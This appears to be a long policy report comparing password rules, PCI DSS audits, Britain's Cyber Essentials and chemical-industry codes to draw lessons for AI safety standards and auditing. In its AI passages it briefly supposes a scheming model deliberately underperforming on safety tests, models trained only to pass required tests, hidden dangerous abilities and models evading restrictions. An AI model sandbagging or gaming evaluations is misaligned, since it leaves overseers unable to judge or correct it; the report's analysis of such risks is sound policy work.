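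Audits and contracts then make the rule harder to drop. An auditor can check in a minute whether a system forces a password change every 90 days, but would have to try cracking the passwords to find out whether they are strong. A customer can just as easily write the 90-day rule into a supplier's contract. A security manager who removes the rule risks failing the audit or breaching the contract, and may get the blame if a break-in follows. The benefit of removing it goes mostly to users, who have no say in the decision.

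There is some evidence that the strictness of password rules depends more on the interests of whoever sets them than on the danger. *Where Do Security Policies Come From?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) compared 75 websites and found no correlation between strict rules and a site's size, the value of what it protected or how often attackers targeted it. Sites that depended on visitors for income tended to have weaker rules, presumably because an annoyed visitor could go elsewhere.

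However, nobody has shown that audits kept the password rules in use. Lee and colleagues mention audit firms that recommend outdated practices as one of several possible reasons. Sites may also want to look secure, have turned their attention to other ways of logging in, or face constraints researchers don't know about. Lee and colleagues call for research that asks administrators about their reasons. The copying is fairly well supported, but until someone does that research, the fear of failing an audit is only a plausible guess.

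### What silence in 2003 would have cost

Supporters of early standards can fairly point out that waiting for good data would have left agencies to put services online with no shared minimum. Burr and colleagues explain that if one user in a thousand picks one of the two most common passwords, an attacker who tries both on 700 accounts has an even chance of getting into at least one. The dictionary check and the limit on wrong guesses both address this attack.

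The appendix was also a small part of a 64-page guideline. Elsewhere in it, Burr and colleagues barred agencies from sending passwords unencrypted over a network and required two separate proofs of identity at the two highest levels. Those requirements did not depend on guesses about how people choose passwords, and agencies would have gone without them too if NIST had waited.

Silence would not have prevented forced changes either, which were already common. It might have made composition rules less widespread, but the sites with no rules in Alroomi and Li's survey were hardly better off. About 12% accepted a single-character password.

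NIST could have published the same guideline but treated the appendix as provisional. It could have asked agencies for password data in return for the guidance, and set a date to check the six-bit bonus against that data. A fixed revision date, as in Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, would not have been enough by itself, because NIST revised the guideline in 2011 and kept the entropy material.

### Passwords and AI evaluations

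Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are at a similar stage to password guidance in 2004. Developers have to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold before anyone knows how well the tests predict real harm. A committee that codified today's tests would no doubt add that a negative result does not prove a model safe. Auditors could easily overlook that warning, because it is much easier to confirm that a company ran a named benchmark than to judge whether it looked hard enough for abilities the benchmark does not cover.

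Users also adapted to the composition rule by meeting it with as little effort as possible. An AI company could do the same by training a model to do well on a required safety test without making it safer in general. A model capable of scheming might even underperform on the test on purpose, a problem that password rules don't have.

AI safety tests can go out of date much faster than password rules. People choose passwords in much the same way from one decade to the next, so the composition rule was about as good in 2017 as in 2004. An AI test can be sound when a committee adopts it and useless a year later, because every new model passes it or every new model fails it. Mistakes in AI tests may also take longer to find. Researchers could check password rules against tens of thousands of real passwords, but AI evaluators cannot wait for a series of catastrophes to see which tests predicted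 them. Companies also have no reason to complain about an outdated safety test that their models easily pass, whereas outdated password rules irritated everyone who had to log in.

Correcting a mistake should be easier in AI, at least at first. NIST's reversal had to reach an enormous number of organisations, many without a security specialist. In AI, only twelve companies have published full frameworks, and all of them employ people who follow the research. A standards body could tell them all about a withdrawn test within a day. This advantage would shrink if legislators and customers copied the test into laws and contracts instead of referring to the current edition of the standard.

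## PCI DSS and breaches at compliant companies

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) kept its 90-day password rule after NIST had dropped the idea. It is closer than NIST's guideline to what people propose for AI, because private companies wrote it, contracts make it compulsory and outside assessors check compliance. Card companies such as Visa and MasterCard created it in 2004 by merging their separate security programmes for businesses that handled card numbers.

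### Who writes, checks and pays

Five card companies founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain the standard. By 2015 the Council had more than 700 participating organisations, including shops, banks and payment processors (PCI Security Standards Council, 2015). It consults them on changes, but it is not a consensus body in ISO's sense. The standard's twelve main requirements range from firewalls to staff policies.

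According to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020), a shop needs an account with a bank to take card payments, and must regularly send the bank proof of compliance to keep it. Banks must prove their own compliance to the card companies. The Council takes no part in enforcement, as its technology chief explained in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*.

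Every shop fills in a self-assessment questionnaire and pays an outside company to scan its website for known weaknesses every quarter. On-site audits, where an assessor inspects systems and interviews staff, are compulsory only for shops with more than six million card transactions a year and some with over a million. Most shops are much smaller, so their compliance is judged largely on their own answers. The longest questionnaire has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31. They found no direct legal penalty for lying, even in American states whose laws refer to the standard.

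The shop also pays the company that scans it. Rahaman and colleagues point out that this may reward leniency, since a strict scanner fails more customers and could lose them to a laxer one. The Council is supposed to counteract this. It tests scanning companies on a trial website before approving them, and it warns or removes some of them after customers complain, but a shop that got an easy pass has no reason to complain. The external auditors in the 2026 White House accord on AI could face the same pressure to be lenient if AI companies choose and pay them.

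### Evidence for a floor

No good comparison exists of security before and after PCI DSS was introduced in 2004. Verizon believes the first global analysis of PCI DSS assessments was in 2010, when the standard was already six years old (*2024 Payment Security Report*, 2024). The case of CardSystems, a payment processor, gives some idea of earlier practice. In 2005 it emerged that thieves had stolen 40 million card numbers from the company, which had kept unencrypted data that its contracts required it to delete. In 2023, 94% of the organisations in Verizon's sample fully met the rule to make stored card numbers unreadable. This contrast suggests progress, but only weakly, because CardSystems was a single notorious failure and may not have been typical.

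Verizon, a telecoms company that also employs PCI assessors, has the longest series of compliance figures. Its assessors visit some months before the annual assessment, and nearly all the organisations they check have passed one before. In 2013, 11.1% of organisations were fully compliant at these interim checks, up 3.6 percentage points from 2012, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014). The share reached 20% the next year. The table gives later figures and the "control gap", the average share of required controls that were missing.

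| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | 48% | 55% | 52% | 37% | 28% | 43% | 39% | 32% | 14% |
| Control gap | 7% | 6% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 4% | 6% | 3% | 5% |

A company is fully compliant only if it has every applicable control in place. In 2023 only one organisation in seven was fully compliant, but the average organisation had about 95% of the controls. This high average is the best evidence that PCI DSS works as a floor, although many of these companies would presumably have had firewalls and antivirus software without the standard.

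The fall in full compliance since 2020 is hard to interpret. Verizon attributes it partly to smaller samples during the pandemic and partly to preparation for a new version of the standard. The main percentages for 2023 are consistent with a sample of 63 organisations, nine of them fully compliant, and those for 2022 are consistent with a sample of only 34. Verizon's assessors have also mostly examined large multinational firms, as Violino (2015) noted, so the series is of little use for judging compliance at small shops.

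Verizon's findings also give some support to the critics' prediction of a ceiling. It reports that most organisations implement only what the standard explicitly requires, when they could, for example, test for vulnerabilities monthly instead of quarterly. Many companies also tend to upgrade their security only when the annual check is near, according to Firstpost's *80 global retailers fall short card data security compliance report*. Verizon sells advice on these problems and so has an interest in finding them, but the interim results suggest that many companies let controls lapse between assessments.

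### Breaches at Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems processes card payments for other businesses. An assessor certified it as compliant in April 2008, according to a company statement published by the blogger Dissent (2009). Criminals broke into its payment network the same year. Another processor, RBS WorldPay, also claimed to have been compliant when attackers got in.

In March 2009 Visa removed both companies from its list of compliant providers. It also put Heartland on probation and announced fines for the banks that sponsored it (*Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay*, 2009). Heartland passed its next annual assessment and was back on the list by early May. According to Visa, Heartland later agreed to a $60 million settlement with banks that had issued Visa cards. Visa did enforce the standard, but the heaviest costs came after the theft.

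Four years later, attackers stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, which had also been marked as compliant. A company of that size would have needed an on-site audit as well as a remote scan to comply, so the problem was not limited to small shops assessing themselves.

The card industry replied that these companies had not been compliant. Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, said in March 2009 that nobody had yet found a breached company that was compliant at the time of its breach. She argued that Heartland would have avoided the attack if it had stayed compliant, according to Computerworld's *Visa post breach criticism PCI standard misplaced*. Verizon later made the same claim about the breaches it had investigated, according to PYMNTS's *Nearly Half Of Global Firms Fail At Payment Security*.

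### Whether the reply can be tested

Richey's claim is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most companies are non-compliant at any given time. Suppose that a fifth of companies are fully compliant, as Verizon found in 2014, and that compliance does nothing to prevent breaches. There is still an 11% chance that ten breached companies would all be non-compliant. With fifty breaches the chance falls to about one in 70,000, so a long enough run of cases would be good evidence that compliance helps, but only if investigators judge breached companies by the same standard as other companies.

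An ordinary assessor is probably less likely to find a lapse than an investigator, who knows that someone got in and can look for how. The assessor doesn't have that lead and checks only a sample of the company's systems. A pass proves only that the company could demonstrate compliance for that sample "at that moment", as Verizon put it in a report quoted by Digital Transactions.

Some requirements are also so broad that a successful attack could count as proof of a violation. In February 2009 a blogger asked the Council whether a company could count as compliant if its firewall failed to protect card data. By late March the blogger had received only an automatic reply, according to *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009). If such a company can never count as compliant, no breach could disprove Richey's claim.

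A fair test would have assessors examine breached and unbreached companies without knowing which were which. Verizon has come closer to this by comparing the two groups, and found that breached companies tend to have lower-than-average compliance. This suggests that the controls help, though assessors' hindsight could explain part of the difference.

Even if Richey is right, her defense of the standard undermines the certificate. Customers and banks want to know whether a company is secure now, and they could not learn that from Visa's list. Finextra's *PCI compliance through the looking glass* called the reply "a clever get-out", because Visa could certify a company and later say that the certificate had covered only the day of the audit.

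### Testing the scanners

Rahaman and colleagues tested the certification process by building a fake online shop with 35 security flaws. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of these, and the rules required the shop to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. They had six commercial services scan the shop, fixed only what each service insisted on, and had the shop rescanned until that service certified it. Four of the services were on the Council's approved list.

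| Scanner | Price | Approved | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Price was a poor guide to quality, since scanner 4 used the same scanning system as scanner 1 at a sixth of the price.

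The scanners failed in two ways, and only one of them suggests bad incentives. Technical difficulty explains the other better than a wish to please the customer does. None of the six scanners found the faults that let an attacker send commands to the shop's database through its login pages, although each sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Two of the companies also sell general website scanners that issue no certificates, and these missed the same faults.

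In the other failure, which is harder to excuse, all six scanning services detected that the shop's database was open to the internet. That should have failed the shop automatically, but only two services required a fix. Rahaman and colleagues conclude that five of the six broke the Council's guidelines by not making the shop fix flaws they had detected (their abstract says all six). This is what one would expect if scanning companies fear losing customers, but a badly configured scanner would produce the same result.

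They then checked 1,203 shopping and payment sites in May 2019, using 17 tests gentle enough for live sites. Of these sites, 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification, and 43% had two or more. Popular sites did only somewhat better, with such a flaw in 82% of those from the top of a popularity ranking and 95% of those from the bottom.

The 86% figure depends heavily on one test, which found that 63% of the sites loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered them. The Council later added explicit rules about scripts on payment pages, so the earlier text may have been less clear about this. Rahaman and colleagues assumed the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but could not confirm this for most of them. Some of the other results are less open to dispute. On 14% of the sites, visitors could still connect without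 encryption, and 5% left a database port open to the internet.

The study did not cover on-site audits, which researchers cannot easily test without an audit firm's cooperation. The breaches at Heartland and Target are a reason to doubt on-site audits too, but two cases can't show how often they fail.

### The postponed encryption deadline

The Council has also had trouble phasing out technology it knew to be unsafe. Many online shops encrypted card details sent from customers' browsers using SSL or its early successor, TLS 1.0, which NIST judged unsafe in 2014. In April 2015 the Council told companies to stop relying on these protocols by 30 June 2016. That December it moved the deadline to 30 June 2018.

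The Council's general manager, Stephen Orfei, said that the switch from SSL and early TLS was technically simple but had raised many business issues. He wanted to protect shops from data theft, but "not at the expense of turning away business". Some payment companies served thousands of customers around the world with different encryption settings, and a sudden change could have cut off some of those customers. In its *Bulletin on Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015), the Council thanked restaurant and retail trade associations for their feedback. The bulletin described the flaws as serious and warned that no patch could adequately fix them.

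The slowest members therefore set the deadline for everyone, although companies could switch sooner and the Council urged them to. The Council still required new systems to use newer encryption from the start and payment service providers to offer it by June 2016, which was a sensible way to limit the damage. But an existing shop that failed its scan because of old encryption could get an exception by showing a plan to replace it, so for up to two more years it could pass with a flaw that the Council considered dangerous.

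Ten months after the new deadline, which was two years later than the original, 62% of the shopping sites that Rahaman and colleagues checked still accepted TLS 1.0. Not all of these sites broke the rules, because the Council allowed old encryption where a company did not rely on it for security. Rahaman and colleagues rated accepting TLS 1.0 a low-severity problem.

### Version 4.0

The standard has also become stricter. Version 4.0, published in 2022, added 64 new requirements and was the largest change since 2004, according to Verizon (2023). It replaced the previous version in March 2024, but companies had until 31 March 2025 to meet all the new requirements (Verizon, 2024). One requires companies to list and authorise every script that runs on a payment page. Criminals increasingly use such scripts to copy card details as customers type them in, and an assessor could have overlooked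 this danger under the older rules.

The standard has generally become stricter, with one exception. In 2024 the Council issued version 4.0.1, which restored an earlier, softer rule that requires companies to install software updates within 30 days only if the updates fix critical vulnerabilities. SAP (2026) passed an assessment against this version in March 2026, so the new text is in use. It is unclear whether the new text has improved security. Verizon thought it was too early to tell when it published its 2024 report.

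The Council could raise the requirements because it owned the text, and the card companies could use their existing contracts to make shops follow the new version. The change still took about three years from publication to the last deadline, which is how long ISO usually takes to produce a standard.

### Auditing AI developers

Card companies have more power over shops than any AI standards body is likely to have over developers. They can cut a shop off from card payments, and they have reason to care about security because fraud costs their member banks money. AI developers have no equivalent gatekeeper, though large customers or cloud providers could agree to require certification. Penalties would also have to come earlier for AI developers. Banks can replace stolen cards and recover part of their losses, but a fine after an AI catastrophe would be little use, so a failed audit should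 be able to stop a release.

The scanner study suggests a way to deal with auditors' incentives. A standards body could test auditors as Rahaman and colleagues tested scanners, by giving them a model with a dangerous ability that its makers had hidden, or safety records with known omissions. It would have to keep changing the test so that auditors couldn't game it, as the Council does with its test for scanning companies. Auditors would also have less reason to be lenient if the standards body assigned them to companies and paid them from a common fund.

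Even with better auditors, a company could let its safeguards lapse after an audit. Verizon's interim checks detect such lapses because they take place between annual assessments. An AI standard could require similar checks without notice, particularly after a developer changes a model or its safeguards. Each certificate should state which model version the auditor examined and when, and should expire when the developer makes a major change.

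## Cyber Essentials and its regular revisions

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is probably the best cybersecurity example of a modest floor. It requires far less than PCI DSS, and the government reviews its requirements every year. Anne W, head of industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the scheme's origin in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024). CESG, a forerunner of the NCSC, had investigated attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but did not use cutting-edge techniques, and CESG concluded that one or more of five basic controls would have stopped them. The government launched a certificate for those five controls in June 2014.

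### What the certificate requires

The Cyber Essentials controls are firewalls, secure configuration (such as removing default passwords and unused software), prompt security updates, limits on what each user account can do, and protection against malware. They are meant to stop common attacks from the internet, and the government says they do not address advanced, targeted ones. The scheme recommends backups but does not require them.

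For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and a licensed certification body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's devices. Both certificates last a year. As in the card industry, the organisation pays the body that assesses it.

The government created much of the early demand by requiring a certificate, from 2014, for central government contracts that involved personal information or certain IT services. In the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the consultancy Pye Tait carried out for DSIT, the British technology ministry, 35% of users gave government contracts as their main reason for first certifying.

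Private customers now matter about as much as government ones. In the year to June 2026, 11% of certificates were for a government contract and 12% for a commercial one, according to the reasons listed in CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* reported a government statement that nobody had certified that year because a customer asked. But the share giving that reason fell to zero in 2024, and CyberSmart, a security company, suspects that the application form had changed.

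### How many businesses have one

CyberSmart divided the certificates issued in a year by the number of private businesses with employees.

| Employees | Certificates, year to June 2026 | Share of businesses | Share a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 52% | 46% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 24% | 20% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Under 10 | 16,555 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| All | 46,245 | 3.3% | 2.7% |

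These shares are approximate because a large company can hold several certificates, and because the certificate total includes public bodies and charities while the business total does not. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 5% of businesses said they were certified. The share was 35% among large businesses and 12% among those with 10 to 49 employees. Some small firms may wrongly believe they are certified.

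Cyber Essentials reaches few of the businesses that most need a floor. Only 17% of businesses surveyed had heard of it. Cost is also a problem. In November 2026, the government began paying 75% of the certification fee for small and medium-sized firms new to the scheme, according to techUK's *Government launches package to support SMEs with cyber resilience* (2026).

### What the controls stop

The main technical test of Cyber Essentials is in *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), by Such, Ciholas and colleagues. They drew 200 software flaws at random from the 10,488 in a public database for the two years before 2015. They examined the networks and settings of four small firms (in finance, scientific services, web development and hotels) and interviewed staff to find which flaws applied to each. Two researchers independently judged whether the scheme's five controls would protect the firm against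 those flaws.

Of the 200 flaws, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls fully dealt with 95 of these (69%), partly dealt with 40 (29%) and did nothing about two. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would be safe only once the software's maker released a fix. Installing updates promptly contributed more than any other control.

The government's evaluation cites a higher figure, 99%, from *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same research. The full and partial cases in the 2019 article add up to 98.5%, so the 99% probably counts partial protection as success.

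Nobody attacked the four firms, so these are judgements about what the controls would do if a firm applied them almost perfectly. A random sample of flaws gives equal weight to those that criminals exploit daily and those they ignore. Such and colleagues also left out phishing, where an attacker tricks someone into giving access. In DSIT's survey, 51% of the businesses that reported any breach or attack had experienced only phishing. The study is good evidence that the controls block the attacks they were designed for, but those are only some of the attacks a small firm faces.

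### What users and insurers report

For the government's evaluation, Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had one. It did not try to measure whether certification reduced attacks, because successful attacks are infrequent and organisations may not disclose them. Most of its findings are therefore based on respondents' opinions. For example, 82% of users were confident that the controls protected them. But the organisations without certificates were similarly confident about their own security, and Pye Tait suspected they were overconfident.

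Seventy-six percent of users said they had taken measures beyond the five controls, such as further training or hiring people to try to break into their systems. This is some evidence that the floor has not become a ceiling, and it is more encouraging than Verizon's finding that most organisations implement only what PCI DSS explicitly requires. However, the figure is self-reported, and some users might have taken these measures without the scheme.

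Customers also seem to treat the certificate as a compliance badge. Nearly half of users (48%) said they saved time on security checks when a potential supplier was certified. That is efficient if the certificate covers the customer's concerns, but a customer at risk from a targeted attack should still make those checks.

The government's preferred evidence for Cyber Essentials is insurance claims. In 2022 data, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy, and ministers now cite 92%. A 2026 UK government press release described the 92% figure as "proving it works". That figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies many certificates, and Anne W does not say how many claims it is based on.

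Firms that certify may differ from those that don't, as researchers have found with voluntary schemes in other industries. A firm that applies may already install updates promptly and train its staff. Certificate holders in Pye Tait's survey rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among firms without certificates, though certification may have caused some of that concern. Certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. Pye Tait did not match the two groups to account for such differences.

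A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every careful firm certifies, no careless firm does, and careless firms would claim four times as often even without the scheme. For every 100 claims by careless firms, an equal number of careful firms would then make 25 without the scheme. If they make eight once certified, certification has reduced their claims by 68%, less than the 92% difference between the two groups. For certification to have no effect, careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones even without the scheme. That is a very large difference, so the scheme probably prevents some claims.

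Carefulness may not be the only difference, though. A firm that gets insurance free with a certificate could forget it is covered, while one that bought the policy is more likely to claim.

The government could get better evidence fairly cheaply. Applicants already state why they want a certificate, so the insurer could compare firms that certified to win a contract with firms that certified voluntarily. If both groups had similarly low claim rates, selection would be a less likely explanation for them. Better still, the government could allocate some of its discounts by lottery and compare the insurance claims of winners and losers.

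However, *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 dissertation, notes that attackers have broken into prominent British organisations that held the certificate at the time. As with Heartland and Target, a few cases cannot show how often the certificate fails.

### How the requirements change

The NCSC owns the requirements and reviews them every year with help from IASME, the company that runs the scheme. The review draws on feedback from the scheme, findings from breach investigations, and IASME's own audits. The NCSC can then change the text without a vote among the organisations that have to comply.

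The latest revision shows how quickly this can happen. IASME announced it in November 2025, in *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme*, and added stricter marking and testing rules in February, in its *Important Update* (2026). The new rules apply to assessments begun after 26 April 2026. Organisations already being assessed got six months to finish under the old rules. Since certificates last a year, the last ones issued under the old rules will expire by about October 2027, less than two years after the first announcement. By contrast, the PCI Council gave companies three years to meet all of version 4.0.

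One requirement that became stricter is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The NCSC revised its rules on multi-factor authentication and cloud services in January 2022, in an update that Slaughter and May's *Cyber Essentials update for 2022* called the biggest since the launch. Since April 2026, an organisation automatically fails if it has not turned on multi-factor authentication for a cloud service that offers it, even if the provider charges extra.

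By contrast, the NCSC has kept the deadline for security updates but now enforces it more strictly. Organisations must install fixes for high-risk and critical flaws within 14 days, and since April 2026 missing that deadline has meant automatic failure. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), the text of the current requirements, justifies the 14 days on the grounds that a longer period would be a serious risk and a shorter one may be impractical. AI models that can write attacks on known flaws, as Astra can, may soon make 14 days too long, which would be a good test of the yearly review.

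IASME also found that a small number of organisations were gaming the Plus assessment. When an assessor found missing updates on the sampled devices, these organisations updated only those devices and passed. Under the 2026 rules, the assessor retests the original sample and a new random one, and an organisation that fails again also loses its basic certificate. The NCSC changed the test because of a problem that IASME found in routine audits. Rahaman and colleagues had to build a fake shop to expose lax PCI scanners.

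The NCSC has also kept discredited password advice out of the scheme. Under the current requirements, organisations should not force regular password changes or impose complexity rules. Reviews that could only add requirements would eventually fill a standard with discredited rules, so reviews should raise the level of protection while still being able to remove bad rules.

The yearly expiry of certificates matters as much as the yearly review. If a contract requires a current Cyber Essentials certificate, the supplier has to meet each new version at its next renewal, without anyone rewriting the contract. NIST had no such way to update the password rules that other organisations had copied into their own documents.

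However, nothing guarantees that the requirements will become stricter. The five controls are the same as in 2014, and many of the 2026 changes only clarify definitions. The NCSC could relax a rule at any review. Most firms can also leave if the scheme becomes too demanding. CyberSmart estimates that 85% of certificates due for renewal between April and June 2026 were renewed, the lowest rate in two years of data. This is not yet good evidence that the stricter rules drove firms away, since many of those firms could still renew under the old ones.

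### Whether the same approach suits severe AI risks

The NCSC could set this floor with confidence because the attacks were common, it knew how to stop them, and it could see when the controls failed. Each of these conditions holds for some AI risks but not for the worst ones.

About 612,000 British businesses reported a breach or attack in DSIT's latest survey, so investigators have plenty of cases to learn from. There is no comparable record of the disasters that developer frameworks are meant to prevent, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that kills thousands, so a committee would have to base its safeguards on threat models. It would have better evidence on the theft of model weights, since a thief can use the same methods as in other break-ins, and on attempts to get round misuse filters, which testers can repeat as often as they like.

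Some AI risks also have better remedies than others. Controlling access and installing software updates promptly would make weights harder to steal, although a well-resourced state might still succeed. Misuse filters stop some requests, but users keep finding ways round them. A model that schemes against its developers has no remedy comparable to a software update that closes a known security hole. A committee could require developers to look for scheming, but it could not honestly tell them which safeguard is enough.

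The condition on failures is the hardest for an AI standard to meet. An assessor can see whether a laptop lacks an update, but may be unable to tell a model with a hidden dangerous ability from one without it. The NCSC can also accept some failures and learn from them, because most cost little. The median business in the survey put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and the costliest 5% started at only £4,000. If a control turns out to be too weak, the NCSC can tighten it the following April. An AI standard could not rely on disasters to reveal which controls are too weak.

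A standard could partly fill the gap by requiring developers to report near misses, such as stolen credentials, bypassed filters and models that evade their restrictions. The standards body could use these reports as the NCSC uses breach investigations, but it would need access to the details, which companies may be reluctant to share with rivals on a committee.

A first AI standard could therefore set firm minimums for securing weights and reporting incidents, while treating capability thresholds and tests for scheming as provisional. Its maintainers would probably have to review the provisional parts more than once a year, as Anthropic does with its own policy.

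## Who joined Responsible Care and ISO 14001, and whether they improved

Firms with a Cyber Essentials certificate make far fewer insurance claims than others, but this may be because careful firms are more likely to certify. Critics of codification often expect instead that a compliance badge will attract laggards who want to look better than they are. Who joins a scheme is a separate question from whether joining changes how a company behaves. Economists call it adverse selection when bad performers join to disguise their record, and moral hazard when companies make less effort because membership shields them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, counts both among the main obstacles to self-regulation.

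The American chemical industry is an unusually good place to study these questions, because plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. Researchers have looked most closely at Responsible Care, the industry's own code, but they have also studied ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that companies in any industry can adopt.

### Separating selection from effect

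Suppose that plants owned by a code's members emit an average of 100 tonnes of toxic chemicals a year before the code starts and 90 tonnes a few years later, while other plants go from 60 tonnes to 48. Most of the later 42-tonne gap reflects who joined, because members' plants already emitted 40 tonnes more than the others before the code started. Someone who saw only the later figures could wrongly conclude that joining nearly doubles a plant's pollution.

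A researcher can estimate the effect of joining by comparing the changes in emissions instead, a method called difference-in-differences. The other plants cut their emissions by 20%. If members would also have cut their emissions by 20% without the code, each member plant would now emit 80 tonnes, so the code has apparently added 10 tonnes per plant. The estimate is wrong if members' emissions would have changed at a different rate without the code. Dirty plants might find cuts harder because their equipment is old, or easier because they have not yet made the cheap improvements.

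Another method uses an instrument, something that makes companies more likely to join but has no other connection with their pollution. Suppose the association that runs the code offers its members cheap insurance in half the country. There, 80% of companies join, compared with 20% elsewhere, and plants emit 6 tonnes more on average. If the two halves are otherwise alike, the extra 60 percentage points of membership must account for the 6 tonnes, so joining adds 10 tonnes per plant (6 divided by 0.6). Real instruments rarely meet these conditions so well, and a bad one can give a less accurate estimate than using none.

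### Who joined Responsible Care

The main American trade association for chemical companies, now the American Chemistry Council, created the Responsible Care code in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The code contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, it required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply with a trivial change, such as using less office paper.

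That example comes from King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the first large statistical test of the code. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". At the time, companies assessed their own progress every year and the chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

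King and Lenox used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they expected for its size and branch of the industry, because some branches, such as synthetic fibres, are much dirtier than others.

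The 130 companies in Responsible Care in 1990 were larger and better known than those outside it, and chemicals made up more of their business. They also had higher emissions than similar companies outside the scheme and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. At first, this appears to confirm that such schemes attract companies with poor environmental performance.

However, most of these companies had not joined the association to get the Responsible Care label. The association had roughly as many members in 1988, before the code took effect, and it then imposed the code on all of them. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than companies that stayed out, but the relationship was weaker. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join, or that clean ones left to avoid being associated with them. Members may also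 have reported their emissions more fully than nonmembers, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

The evidence shows that a disproportionate number of poor performers held the badge, which is enough to make it misleading to outsiders, but it is much less clear that the badge attracted them.

### Whether members cut their pollution

King and Lenox found that, measured against similar facilities, Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. The difference was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation of annual changes was about 0.4. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during those years, so it is weak evidence. King and Lenox are more confident that Responsible Care did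 not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

They also compared the years before and after the code began. After 1990, the annual reduction in emissions increased by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing attention to companies that had not signed up. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the code's benefits. But anything else that changed around 1990 could also explain the pattern. Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

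The later results are worse for Responsible Care. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to an equivalent non-member plant. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of reductions.

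Some of their instruments come from a company's other plants. Suppose Dow Chemical has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure. Joining the code then costs Dow less, since it has to make some of the improvements anyway. If it joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey should affect pollution in Louisiana only through membership. That assumption fails if Dow also uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, although such sharing would tend to make membership look more effective than it is.

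The 15.9% estimate is not very stable. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared air pollution per employee across 2,735 plants. In an ordinary regression, member plants polluted about 20% more per employee than others. When they used instrumental variables to account for which plants joined, the difference fell to between 3% and 5% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so most of the apparent harm in that sample came from who had joined. The draft and the published article agree that the code did not reduce pollution, but it is uncertain how much harm it did, if any.

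In the draft, membership also had its worst effect at plants that had been relatively clean, while some of the dirtiest may have improved a little. Clean plants could have relaxed because membership already gave them a good reputation. Critics who think codification would act as a ceiling fear the same will happen to the leading AI companies, but this is only one result from an unpublished version of the study.

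### Why accidents went the other way

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care made plants safer. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001, and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Membership reduced these accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69%.

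In the raw figures, member plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, according to the pair's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. The estimated benefit of membership therefore depends on the claim that member plants were much more hazardous to begin with.

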